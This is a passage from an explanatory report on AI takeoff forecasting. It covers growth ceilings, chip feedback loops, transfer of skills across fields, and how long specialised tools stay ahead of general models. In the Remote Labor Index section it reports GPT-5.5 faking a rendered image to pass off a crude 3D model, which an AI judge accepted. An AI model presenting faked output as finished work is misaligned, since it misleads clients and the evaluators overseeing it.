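- **The starting system.** A flaw in the first AI to improve itself could make progress stall before it reaches any of the other limits.

The way progress slows down near a ceiling also matters. Ord suggests adding a braking term to the growth equation. For exponential growth with a ceiling at K, this gives:

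dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The percentage growth rate is then k(1 − A/K). When A is 1% of the ceiling K, the rate is only 1% lower than it would be with no ceiling, and it doesn't halve until A reaches half the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, that happens just before the last of about 20 doublings. Davidson and Houlden's r falls from the first doubling, so in their model the same ceiling slows progress much sooner. Neither paper has direct evidence for its version, but if Ord's is closer to the truth, measurements would give little warning that a ceiling was near.

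Acceleration can also end long before capability reaches any ceiling. In Ord's four phases, it ends once generations cannot get any shorter, so faster-than-exponential growth could be brief, and most of the total gain could come after it.

### Better chips, and more of them

Once software stops improving, AI can still become more capable if it has more computing power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, add two hardware loops to the software loop. In one, AI improves chip technology. In the other, AI and robots produce more chips. This leads to three types of explosion:

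- **Software:** AI improves only algorithms, data and code.
- **AI technology:** AI also improves chip designs and the methods for making chips.
- **Full stack:** AI and robots also build the chips, along with the factories and equipment they require.

The hardware loops are slower because factories have to make the new chips, and a better design doesn't speed up the chips already in a company's data centres. If new chips are twice as fast and make up a tenth of the stock, total computing power rises by only 10%. The fastest hardware gains would probably come from better designs that existing factories can make.

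More chips would have a large effect even without a new feedback loop. If the stock of chips kept doubling every seven months, as it does now, a company whose software could improve no further could still run about 380 times as many AI researchers after five years. This growth would become an explosion only if AI shortened the doubling time.

AI could also start the hardware loops during the software explosion by designing chips and planning factories, and the first results might arrive just as the software gains run out. The AI Futures Project thinks a year might be long enough for automated chip research and production to make a substantial difference. Hardware therefore matters less for takeoffs of a few months, but it makes a stalled takeoff less likely to stay stalled for many years.

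### How older forecasts have done

Forecasts of when AI will match people go back much further than forecasts of takeoff. The AI Futures Project reviewed several of these older forecasts of human-level AI in 2025. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, which was far too early, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s, which now looks much more plausible than it did then.

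More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2020, Cotra estimated a median date of 2050 from the computing power needed to train something like a human brain. Davidson's takeoff model originally gave 2040, but compute and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed, and updating those inputs moved the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined human-level AI.

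*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a self-assessment of the AI 2027 scenario, found that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. The scenario had been right that early 2026 would be about automated coding, and roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. But China had not merged its AI projects as in the scenario, and surveys showed much less public concern about AI than expected.

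In August, AI's effect on the speed of research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead. AI research did speed up during those months, but much of the change probably comes from METR's new estimate. If METR overestimates AI's contribution, the lead is less than five months.

The AI Futures Project also now seems to have been wrong to revise its forecast to a later date in December 2025. Its original forecast of 2027 is closer to what it expects today than the revised forecast of 2032, even though the revision used a more detailed model. None of this tests its forecasts of how long a takeoff would last. AI 2027 assumed research would run five times faster with a superhuman coder and 25 times faster with a superhuman researcher, and AI has not yet reached either milestone.

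## Would gains in AI research carry over to other fields?

Gains in AI research would probably carry over to much of the other work people do on computers. They would carry over more slowly where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones, or where feedback takes months. Most takeoff forecasts depend on gains carrying over to other fields. An AI that could replace every researcher at an AI company would speed up AI development, but it would not transform medicine unless it, or a system it built, also became good at medicine.

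### A loop that needs only one skill

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, only narrow capability, the ability to find better algorithms, feeds back into AI research. The feedback loop can therefore accelerate while broad capability, the ability to do economically valuable work, hardly changes. They accept that this division is too simple, and think faster progress in narrow capability would probably extend to other tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming.

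Broad capability accelerates only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep passing through to it. Let ε (epsilon) be the passthrough, meaning the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. The condition is then:

p + (d log ε / d log A) > 1

Here p is the growth exponent, which must be above 1 for efficiency to accelerate. The second term is the "superelasticity", the percentage by which the passthrough changes when efficiency rises by 1%. If the passthrough is constant, this term is zero, and broad capability accelerates whenever efficiency does. If the passthrough falls as efficiency rises, the term is negative, and broad capability can decelerate while efficiency accelerates.

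In the earlier worked example, p was 1.2, so each doubling of efficiency raised its growth rate by 15%. If the passthrough falls by 10% with each doubling, the growth rate of broad capability still rises, but only by about 3% per doubling. If the passthrough falls by 20%, that growth rate drops by about 8% per doubling. At that 20% decline, if the first doubling of efficiency raised broad capability by 10%, even infinitely many doublings would raise it by only about 61% in total.

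A similar term explains the growth spurts described earlier, in which AI can improve only the second of two sub-algorithms. If the computing costs of the two add up, total efficiency is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

When a task has two equally efficient components, making the second 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the second is nine times as efficient as the first, another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.1%, because the first accounts for nearly all of the resources used. Progress on broad work could stall in the same way if the work required both reasoning and accurate vision, and AI research improved only the reasoning.

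Cunningham and colleagues think the superelasticity is close to zero when they measure capability by ECI scores, because those scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. But the ECI favours questions with clear answers, so this is weak evidence about broad capability. They suggest that the passthrough could fall if ordinary scaling made AI better than people at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data held AI back in other practical areas.

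### Does training in one field help in others?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on a coding test and scores on a test of difficult general knowledge, although few models had been scored on both.

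These correlations are weak evidence about a takeoff because developers have mostly improved all skills together, by training larger models on more data of every kind. If AI researchers concentrated on making AI better at AI research, that skill could improve without similar gains in other fields.

Experiments that train a model in one field and test it in others are more informative. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at maths had not carried their gains over to other fields. The training method seemed to matter most. To check this, they trained the same 14-billion-weight model on maths problems in two ways: reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate a stronger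 model's worked solutions. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

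Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's maths, but imitation made it much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved every skill in the table, though the gains in medicine and following instructions were small. The model had come straight from pretraining, so some of the larger gains may just come from learning how to set out an answer.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to one field at a time and found that training in some fields helped in other fields much more than training in the rest did.

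For a takeoff, the most important kind of transfer is from tasks that a program can check to open-ended ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that transfer is weaker in this direction than in the other. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths itself. But when a program rewarded correct answers instead, gains on open-ended tasks soon levelled off, whatever the model practised on. The experiments used small models that answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so frontier agents may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that an AI company could not rely on checkable research tasks alone to train models that write or manage well.

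### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures broad capability more directly. Its 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, include work in architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

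AI was getting better at a wide range of computer work during the same year it began to speed up AI research noticeably. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 and about 16% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes improvements to the way it ran the agents in July. The agents could see and operate a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, had up to 24 hours per project, and revised their work after criticism from a second agent. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run.

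The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Hong's tests of AI on Epoch AI's own work support this conclusion.

The index's results are also a reason not to apply METR's time horizons to other fields. The Center for AI Safety found that AI did not fail more often on projects that take people longer. Models took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A model that can complete a programming task that takes a person a week may therefore fail at a task in another field that takes a person an hour.

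### Simple questions about pictures

Vision is one of the clearest gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and the same five models averaged 86% on a stricter measure, an estimate of how often a model would get all four right four times in a row.

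Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on the visual questions and worst on those about maths and following procedures.

More reasoning hardly helped with vision. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its reliability from 55% to 98% on the maths and procedural questions, but only from 67% to 70% on the visual ones. This matters because better reasoning is one of the main ways progress on maths and code might help in other fields.

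However, models probably misread ordinary pictures less often than the exam suggests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90% reliability on the visual questions, compared with 62% for Claude Fable 5.2, so current ways of building models don't seem to make poor vision unavoidable.

### Fields where feedback is slow

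In fields such as biology, slow experiments limit the pace of research as well as the supply of training data. If an experiment takes three months and each round depends on the last, even a perfect scientist can learn from only four rounds a year. Better AI could choose more informative experiments and run many at once, but it would still have to wait for each round to finish.

Chan and colleagues therefore think AI could become superhuman in narrow areas, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. They add that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because people would still need time to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations.

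Uneven progress could be dangerous. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer each dose of a vaccine.

### Could an AI researcher build the missing skills?

The best argument for broad gains is that making AI better at a new field is itself AI research. Even if skill at this research did not carry over directly to law or architecture, an AI that excelled at it could collect examples of good work in those fields, write practice tasks, design a way to score the answers and train a new model. In the growth model, this would keep the passthrough from falling.

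Developers have already reduced some weaknesses quickly. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, reliability on the exam's visual questions rose from 31% to 62%, while reliability on reasoning and language questions barely changed. Anthropic lists vision among the areas it improved, but we don't know how much of the work AI did. *Transferability for General Reasoning* also proposes a way to choose training tasks automatically, favouring tasks that change the model's weights in ways that also help in other fields.

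Cunningham and colleagues describe a faster route, in which a narrow system trying to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. A system using that algorithm could learn a new job much as a new employee does, so narrow progress would quickly become broad. But they think AI might be good at steady, measurable improvements and much worse at finding breakthroughs like this one. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, agents did the engineering well but gave up on difficult ideas too soon, which fits that concern.

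Scoring the answers may be the hardest part. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with the average human score for earlier models. But it accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires computer skills that the agents lacked too.

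A model trained to score well with such a judge might learn to produce better fakes. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help developers choose between them. Human experts could give more reliable scores, but they are slow and expensive, and in biology even they may have to wait for an experiment. The AI researcher would also have to divide a limited supply of chips between building these skills and improving its own research, and improving its own research might bring larger gains at first.

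### Telling narrow acceleration from broad

The most useful measurement would be how much broad capability rises with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, across several generations of models. If efficiency accelerated, the acceleration would be broad if that gain stayed the same or grew, and narrow if it shrank quickly enough. With p at 1.2, the dividing line is a fall of about 13% per doubling.

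To measure whether gains in AI research carry over to other fields, researchers would need people to score real work from many fields, including some with slow feedback and some that AI companies have not trained their models for. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, but this finding can't answer the question because it applies only to well-specified tasks.

If scores on the Remote Labor Index follow the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes for other benchmarks, the ability behind them rose about 1.3 times as fast from July to November as it had from October to July. This would be a first hint that broad capability is accelerating too, but it relies on only three scores, and one strong new model could produce the same pattern. The better tools introduced in July also exaggerate how fast the models themselves improved in the earlier period. Rerunning the old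 and new models with the same tools and budget would give a fairer comparison.

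## How long do specialised tools stay ahead of general systems?

General systems have often caught up with specialised tools within a year on tasks that are mostly reading and writing text. Specialised tools still lead in chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. If this pattern continues, a company whose general models suddenly improved might soon have the best AI for tutoring or financial analysis, but not for forecasting hurricanes.

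The table lists some well-known cases. Each lag runs from the specialised tool's success to the first time a general system matched it, or to December 2026 if none has.

| Task | Specialised tool | General system that matched it | Lag | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2, May 2023 | GPT-4, November 2023 | 6 months | Better prompting |
| Financial text | BloombergGPT, March 2023 | GPT-4, May 2023 | 2 months | A stronger model that was already available |
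| Programming contests | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, December 2024 | 3 to 5 months | More reinforcement learning |
| Olympiad maths | AlphaProof, July 2024 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, July 2025 | 12 months | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Chess | Deep Blue, May 1997 | None | Over 29 years | – |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | None known | 6 years | – |
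| Cyclone forecasts | WeatherNext, August 2026 | None known | 4 months | – |

### Where general systems caught up

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training a general language model further on medicine. Six months later, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reported that GPT-4, with no special medical training, beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine sets of questions in a standard medical collection. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised model and was the first system to score above 90%.

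The improvement came from Medprompt, a prompting method with no parts specific to medicine. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes its three parts. For each new question, a program finds similar questions with worked answers and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 then reasons step by step. It also answers several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the program combines the results.

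GPT-4 came out in March 2023, two months before Google published Med-PaLM 2. The six-month lag therefore measures how long researchers took to get the best results from an existing general model, not how long it took to build one that was good enough.

The finance case is similar. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on a huge archive of financial documents mixed with ordinary text, and described it two weeks after GPT-4 came out. By May, researchers had found that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of the financial text tasks they compared.

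OpenAI built a specialised programming tool, o1-ioi, by giving its general model o1 extra training in programming and a hand-designed strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and used rules devised by people to choose which to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a general model. o3 wrote only 1,000 candidates per problem and chose among them in a much simpler way, but it scored higher than o1-ioi and passed the gold-medal threshold with 50 submissions. As a result of reinforcement learning, o3's own reasoning included part of the hand-designed strategy.

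The lag is about three months if it ends when OpenAI invited outsiders to apply to test o3, which *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) dates to 20 December 2024. It is five months if it ends when OpenAI published the comparison. Unlike o1-ioi, o3 did not compete live, and the problems had been public for months by the time it attempted them.

AlphaProof, a more specialised system, wrote mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer could check. Together with a separate geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored one point short of a gold medal, but it needed up to three days for a problem. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 problems, writing in ordinary language and working within the contest's time limits. The problems were different, so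 this isn't an exact comparison. But general systems have since gone far beyond olympiad level, as the Millennium Prize problem mentioned earlier shows.

*ELBench* (2026) tested two models with extra training for education, which it describes as among the strongest of their kind. Within months of those models' release, general models had matched or passed their education scores through ordinary updates. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about real experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science models averaged 25.0%. The paper acknowledges that the general models may have done better because some were larger or had better training.

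### Medical work beyond exams

The evidence conflicts on whether specialised tools answer doctors' questions at work better than general models do. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the study, 149 practising doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions, each in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45% of comparisons and preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and the rest were ties. OpenEvidence also beat the other two models, and its overall lead was largest on the quality of its sources.

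However, the company behind OpenEvidence supplied the questions from its own platform and sent out the surveys, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 25 percentage points on those questions but 14 on questions from a public benchmark. Length may also have affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and every system was rated more accurate when its answer was the longer one.

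By contrast, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* found that ChatGPT-5 Thinking did better than both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device, in blinded ratings from several medical centres. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites another comparison in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools. The results across studies are mixed, so the choice of questions and judges may matter more than whether a system is specialised. Developers have since released successors to the general models in these studies.

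Specialised tools have a clearer lead in labelling medical text. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 beat all the other language models tested, including medical ones. But it scored 71.3 at picking out disease names, compared with 90.0 for the best specialised system, on a measure that penalises both missed and false names. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) shows that specialised models were still more accurate in November 2026 at matching medical terms to the right entries in a standard vocabulary, and that general models often made entries up.

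General systems can therefore still trail specialised tools even on text tasks like these. Labelling probably depends less on understanding medicine than on knowing one particular list and the conventions for using it, which a small model can learn from labelled examples.

### Chess engines and language models

Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the available points. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had general models play 32 games each against chess engines to estimate the models' ratings on the scale used by the website Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071, while the median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730.

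Newer models are better, but it isn't clear by how much. The small independent leaderboard chessbenchllm rates Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, at 2243, based on only 13 games, with a 95% confidence interval of 2038 to 2449. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 39 general models played one another, and Gemini 4 Carbon rated 333 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding those points to Bhaskar and colleagues' rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives about 2530, although a gap between language models may not carry over to games against engines.

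The best specialised players are rated far above both figures. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that evaluates positions with a neural network. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Bhaskar and colleagues rate one of Leela's networks at 2987 when it plays without looking ahead. Against that network, Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 1 to 7 points in every 100 games.

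Complete engines also search huge numbers of possible continuations, which makes them much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on a list for computer engines. Ratings on that list and on Lichess have different zero points, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

Even ratings on similar scales can disagree. Bhaskar and colleagues rate Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to its 2178 on chessbenchllm, but they rate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, compared with 1587 on chessbenchllm. OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1334 on chessbenchllm, whereas *LLM CHESS* (2025) put it at about 758 with low reasoning effort.

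On chessbenchllm alone, progress was very fast and then slowed. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, is rated 148. The best rating reached 1963 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, then rose only 280 more points in the following year. At that rate, general models would need almost three more years to match the Leela network without search. If Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2530 is accurate, the recent pace has been faster and they might need only about a year. They would then still have to match the complete engines.

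The specialised engines are improving too. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a new network design that made Leela more than 100 points stronger. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points between two versions released 14 months apart. Stockfish's developers test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year.

### AlphaZero was a general method

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the version of Stockfish it faced after learning chess entirely by playing against itself. The same general learning method also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each trained network played only one game. The system that beat Stockfish was therefore a chess program, though people sometimes describe the result as a general AI beating a specialised one.

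Bhaskar and colleagues recount that Stockfish's developers later adopted neural networks for evaluating positions but kept their own approach to search. Stockfish and Leela, an open-source descendant of AlphaZero, are now close rivals. Stockfish has the higher rating, but Leela has beaten it in several tournaments with the new network. So a general method can greatly improve specialised tools without replacing them, and its success is little evidence of how soon one general system could do the same work.

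### Protein structures and storms

AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It won the field's main blind contest by a wide margin in 2020. No general language model seems to have matched it or its successors in a published test without using such a tool.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model whose three-day cyclone forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The test used storms from 2023 and 2024 and covered their tracks, strength and wind structure. Forecasters had previously taken about a decade to make a gain of this size.

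The specialised tool was compared with other weather models, and nobody seems to have tested a general system on the same task. It therefore leads by default, and the size of its lead is unknown.

WeatherNext is more general than the traditional models used in weather forecasting. Forecasters had relied on coarse global models to predict a storm's path and detailed local models to predict its strength. WeatherNext predicts both, using data about 100 times coarser than traditional models need. It was trained on both global weather and past storms. A tool that covers a whole field can therefore beat narrower ones, even in a field that language models can't yet handle.

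### Why some fields fall first

Specialised tools first lost their lead in fields where people had already written down most of the relevant knowledge. *ELBench* suggests that extra training in education adds little because most teaching material is public and general models have already learned from it. The same is true of medical textbooks and much financial writing. BloombergGPT was also trained on Bloomberg's private archive, but this didn't outweigh the advantages of a stronger general model.

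General systems may lack the data that specialised weather and protein tools learn from. WeatherNext was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. A language model's training text may include a great deal about hurricanes, but it doesn't contain the measurements needed to predict where one will be in three days. Developers could choose to train a general system on such measurements, but better reasoning alone would not supply them.

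Chess shows that the form of the data matters too. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, a small language model connected to a Leela network that reads the board. An early version was rated 1782. When they replaced the Leela network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the rating fell to 514, and the model lost every game. The list contained the same information, but the language model could not make good use of it. The finished version, with the Leela network and further training, reached 2697. It has 4 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as the frontier models it beat.

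Search explains only part of the gap between language models and specialised chess systems. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* cites a Google DeepMind network with 270 million weights that learned to judge positions directly and reached a rating of 2895 on Lichess without search. Language models would therefore need to judge positions much better to match such networks, and would also need fast search to match Stockfish.

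General systems can sometimes catch up with specialised tools without imitating them. In programming and olympiad maths, they did so after reinforcement learning taught them to reason for longer and check their work. Chess has clear tests of success, as those subjects do, which suggests that the remaining gap in chess comes partly from what developers choose to train on. One of OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, has a rating of 1643 on chessbenchllm, while GPT-4 has a rating of 6. No other general model on the leaderboard passed GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct until Gemini 3 Pro, which was released more than two years later.

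A system's results can also differ greatly between similar games. In Plomecka and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 came 6th of 39 at checkers but 26th at chess. A developer might close much of that gap with extra chess training, but a system that needed separate training for every game would lose some of the advantage of being general.

Having many tools can also make a general agent less effective. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models in a separate setting for each field and in one setting that combined several fields. Most models did 10% to 30% worse in the combined setting. These were older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the loss may be smaller now.

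### Cost per answer

A general system that matches a specialised tool's accuracy can still be a poor replacement because it costs too much. In Plomecka and colleagues' chess games, Gemini 4 Carbon cost about 16 cents a move and GPT-6 Astra about 31 cents. Over 40 moves, that comes to $6.40 and $12.30. Stockfish is free, runs on an ordinary computer and plays far better. Analysing a million positions with Gemini 4 Carbon would cost about $160,000.

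These costs depend heavily on how much reasoning the model does. On chessbenchllm, Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 35 cents a game at medium reasoning effort. It lost its only game at high effort, which cost $8.13.

Speed matters as much as money in forecasting. WeatherNext can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Forecasters now use it to generate 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, which would take less than 17 hours on one chip and can take much less on several. This helps them spot unlikely but dangerous outcomes, such as a storm that suddenly strengthens. A general system that reasoned at length about every scenario would probably be too slow, even if its forecasts were equally good.

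Some of the general systems that caught up with specialised tools were also more efficient. GPT-4 with Medprompt needed about a tenth as many model calls as the best specialised method, and o3 needed far fewer candidate programs than o1-ioi. These counts don't translate directly into prices, since one call to a larger model can cost more. Specialised software around a model can also be inefficient. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* cites a study in which medical agents used more than ten times as many tokens as plain language models for a modest gain in accuracy.

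Specialisation may remain worthwhile for small, cheap models. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), extra medical training helped a 7-billion-weight model beat its original version in 66% of comparisons. The same approach made a 24-billion-weight model worse, possibly because of how the researchers combined the trained model with the original. Small models don't always benefit either. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an 8-billion-weight model with medical training understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart.

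General systems are quickly becoming cheaper. In Plomecka and colleagues' chess results, Gemini 3.7 Flash outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, at about a ninth of the cost per move. Being cheaper will therefore protect some specialised tools only for a while, probably longest where users need millions of answers or an answer within a fraction of a second.

### What rate of overtaking do these cases support?

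The cases in the table don't support a single rate of overtaking. In the four where a general system caught up, specialised tools led for about 24 months in total, or about six months per case, counting four months for programming.

But this calculation leaves out every tool that is still ahead. Chess engines, AlphaFold and WeatherNext have led for a combined total of about 431 months. Including them gives four overtakings in 455 months, or one every nine and a half years. Arguably, the decades before general language models were any good shouldn't count. Counting chess and proteins only from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives one overtaking every two and a half years. The result depends almost entirely on which cases and years are included.

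The list is also biased towards famous contests. Researchers are more likely to publish a general model's win over a well-known specialist than a chatbot's continued failure to replace an industrial control program. Many specialised tools have probably never faced a general system in a fair test. Some may also have lost their lead long before anyone checked, as GPT-4's early release suggests.

Another problem is that most of the completed cases compare a new general system with an older tool's fixed score. Google might have retaken the lead by building a successor to Med-PaLM 2 on a better model. Chess engines look harder to overtake partly because their developers keep improving them. Exam scores may also overstate general models' abilities, since their training data can include the questions or close copies.

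For text tasks with clear answers and plenty of public material, a reasonable guess is that specialised tools stay ahead for a few months to about a year. The lead should be shorter if a stronger general model already exists. The medical labelling tasks suggest that this guess doesn't hold for all text tasks. For tasks that depend on other kinds of data or on fast search, the cases so far give only a minimum length for the lead.

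Faster AI progress would affect some specialised tools' leads more than others. If general models improved twice as fast, a 12-month lead might shrink to six months where a general system needs only a better model to catch up. A weather tool could keep its lead much longer if nobody trained a general system on weather data. Faster progress might also help engineers improve the specialised tool.

In a fairer test, researchers would choose the specialised tools before anyone knew how general systems would perform on their tasks. They could then test each major general model against the latest version of every tool, recording accuracy and the time and cost per answer. After a few years, they could estimate how quickly, if at all, general systems catch up in each kind of field.

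## Could many specialised tools together match a general system?

Many specialised tools together could probably match a general system on work that people know how to divide into familiar parts. They would fall behind on new problems unless something with broad abilities chose the tools, passed work between them and handled whatever they couldn't. In 2026 a general model usually does this, so the most capable systems combine a general model with specialised tools.

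This matters for takeoff because, if a collection of specialised tools could do AI research, the feedback loop could accelerate AI progress without a general system.

### AI research as a set of services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest case for specialised tools. Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested thinking of AI as a set of services, each of which does a task for a person or another program, usually within limits on time and resources. A machine translation service, for example, takes in text and returns a translation, and the job ends there. An excellent translation system might need deep knowledge of physics and history, but would use it only to translate.

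His argument about AI research has three steps:

1. Advances in AI make it possible to automate all human tasks, a few at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI therefore make it possible to automate all of AI research.

Drexler added that this research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them requires all-round ability. If one service finds a better training algorithm, developers can use it to train new versions of the other services, which can then find further improvements. The whole collection gets better, although no system in it modifies itself.

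Drexler saw no obvious limit to how fast such a loop could run. So he thought an intelligence explosion could happen, but he rejected the idea that it needs a self-improving agent.

Drexler called a collection of AI services that could eventually do any task "comprehensive AI services". Its generality would come from one kind of service, the development of new services. His slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), say that the "C" serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

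Such a collection needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as vectors (lists of numbers) and choosing the service whose vector points in the direction most similar to the task's. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the matching numbers, adds them up and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. If a task is at (3, 4) and a service is at (4, 3), both vectors have length 5, and the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A service at (4, −3) scores 0. Real systems use up to thousands of numbers per vector, and Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 closest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, a development service builds a new one, so the first use is slow and expensive.

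Drexler also saw little reason to build a self-improving agent. He expected the ability to improve AI to appear before superhuman ability at everything else, and developers could use it in ordinary research straight away. Building it into one opaque system would be harder, with no clear benefit. Separate services would also be easier to test, and developers could make them compete or use some to critique others.

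### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument seven years earlier in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

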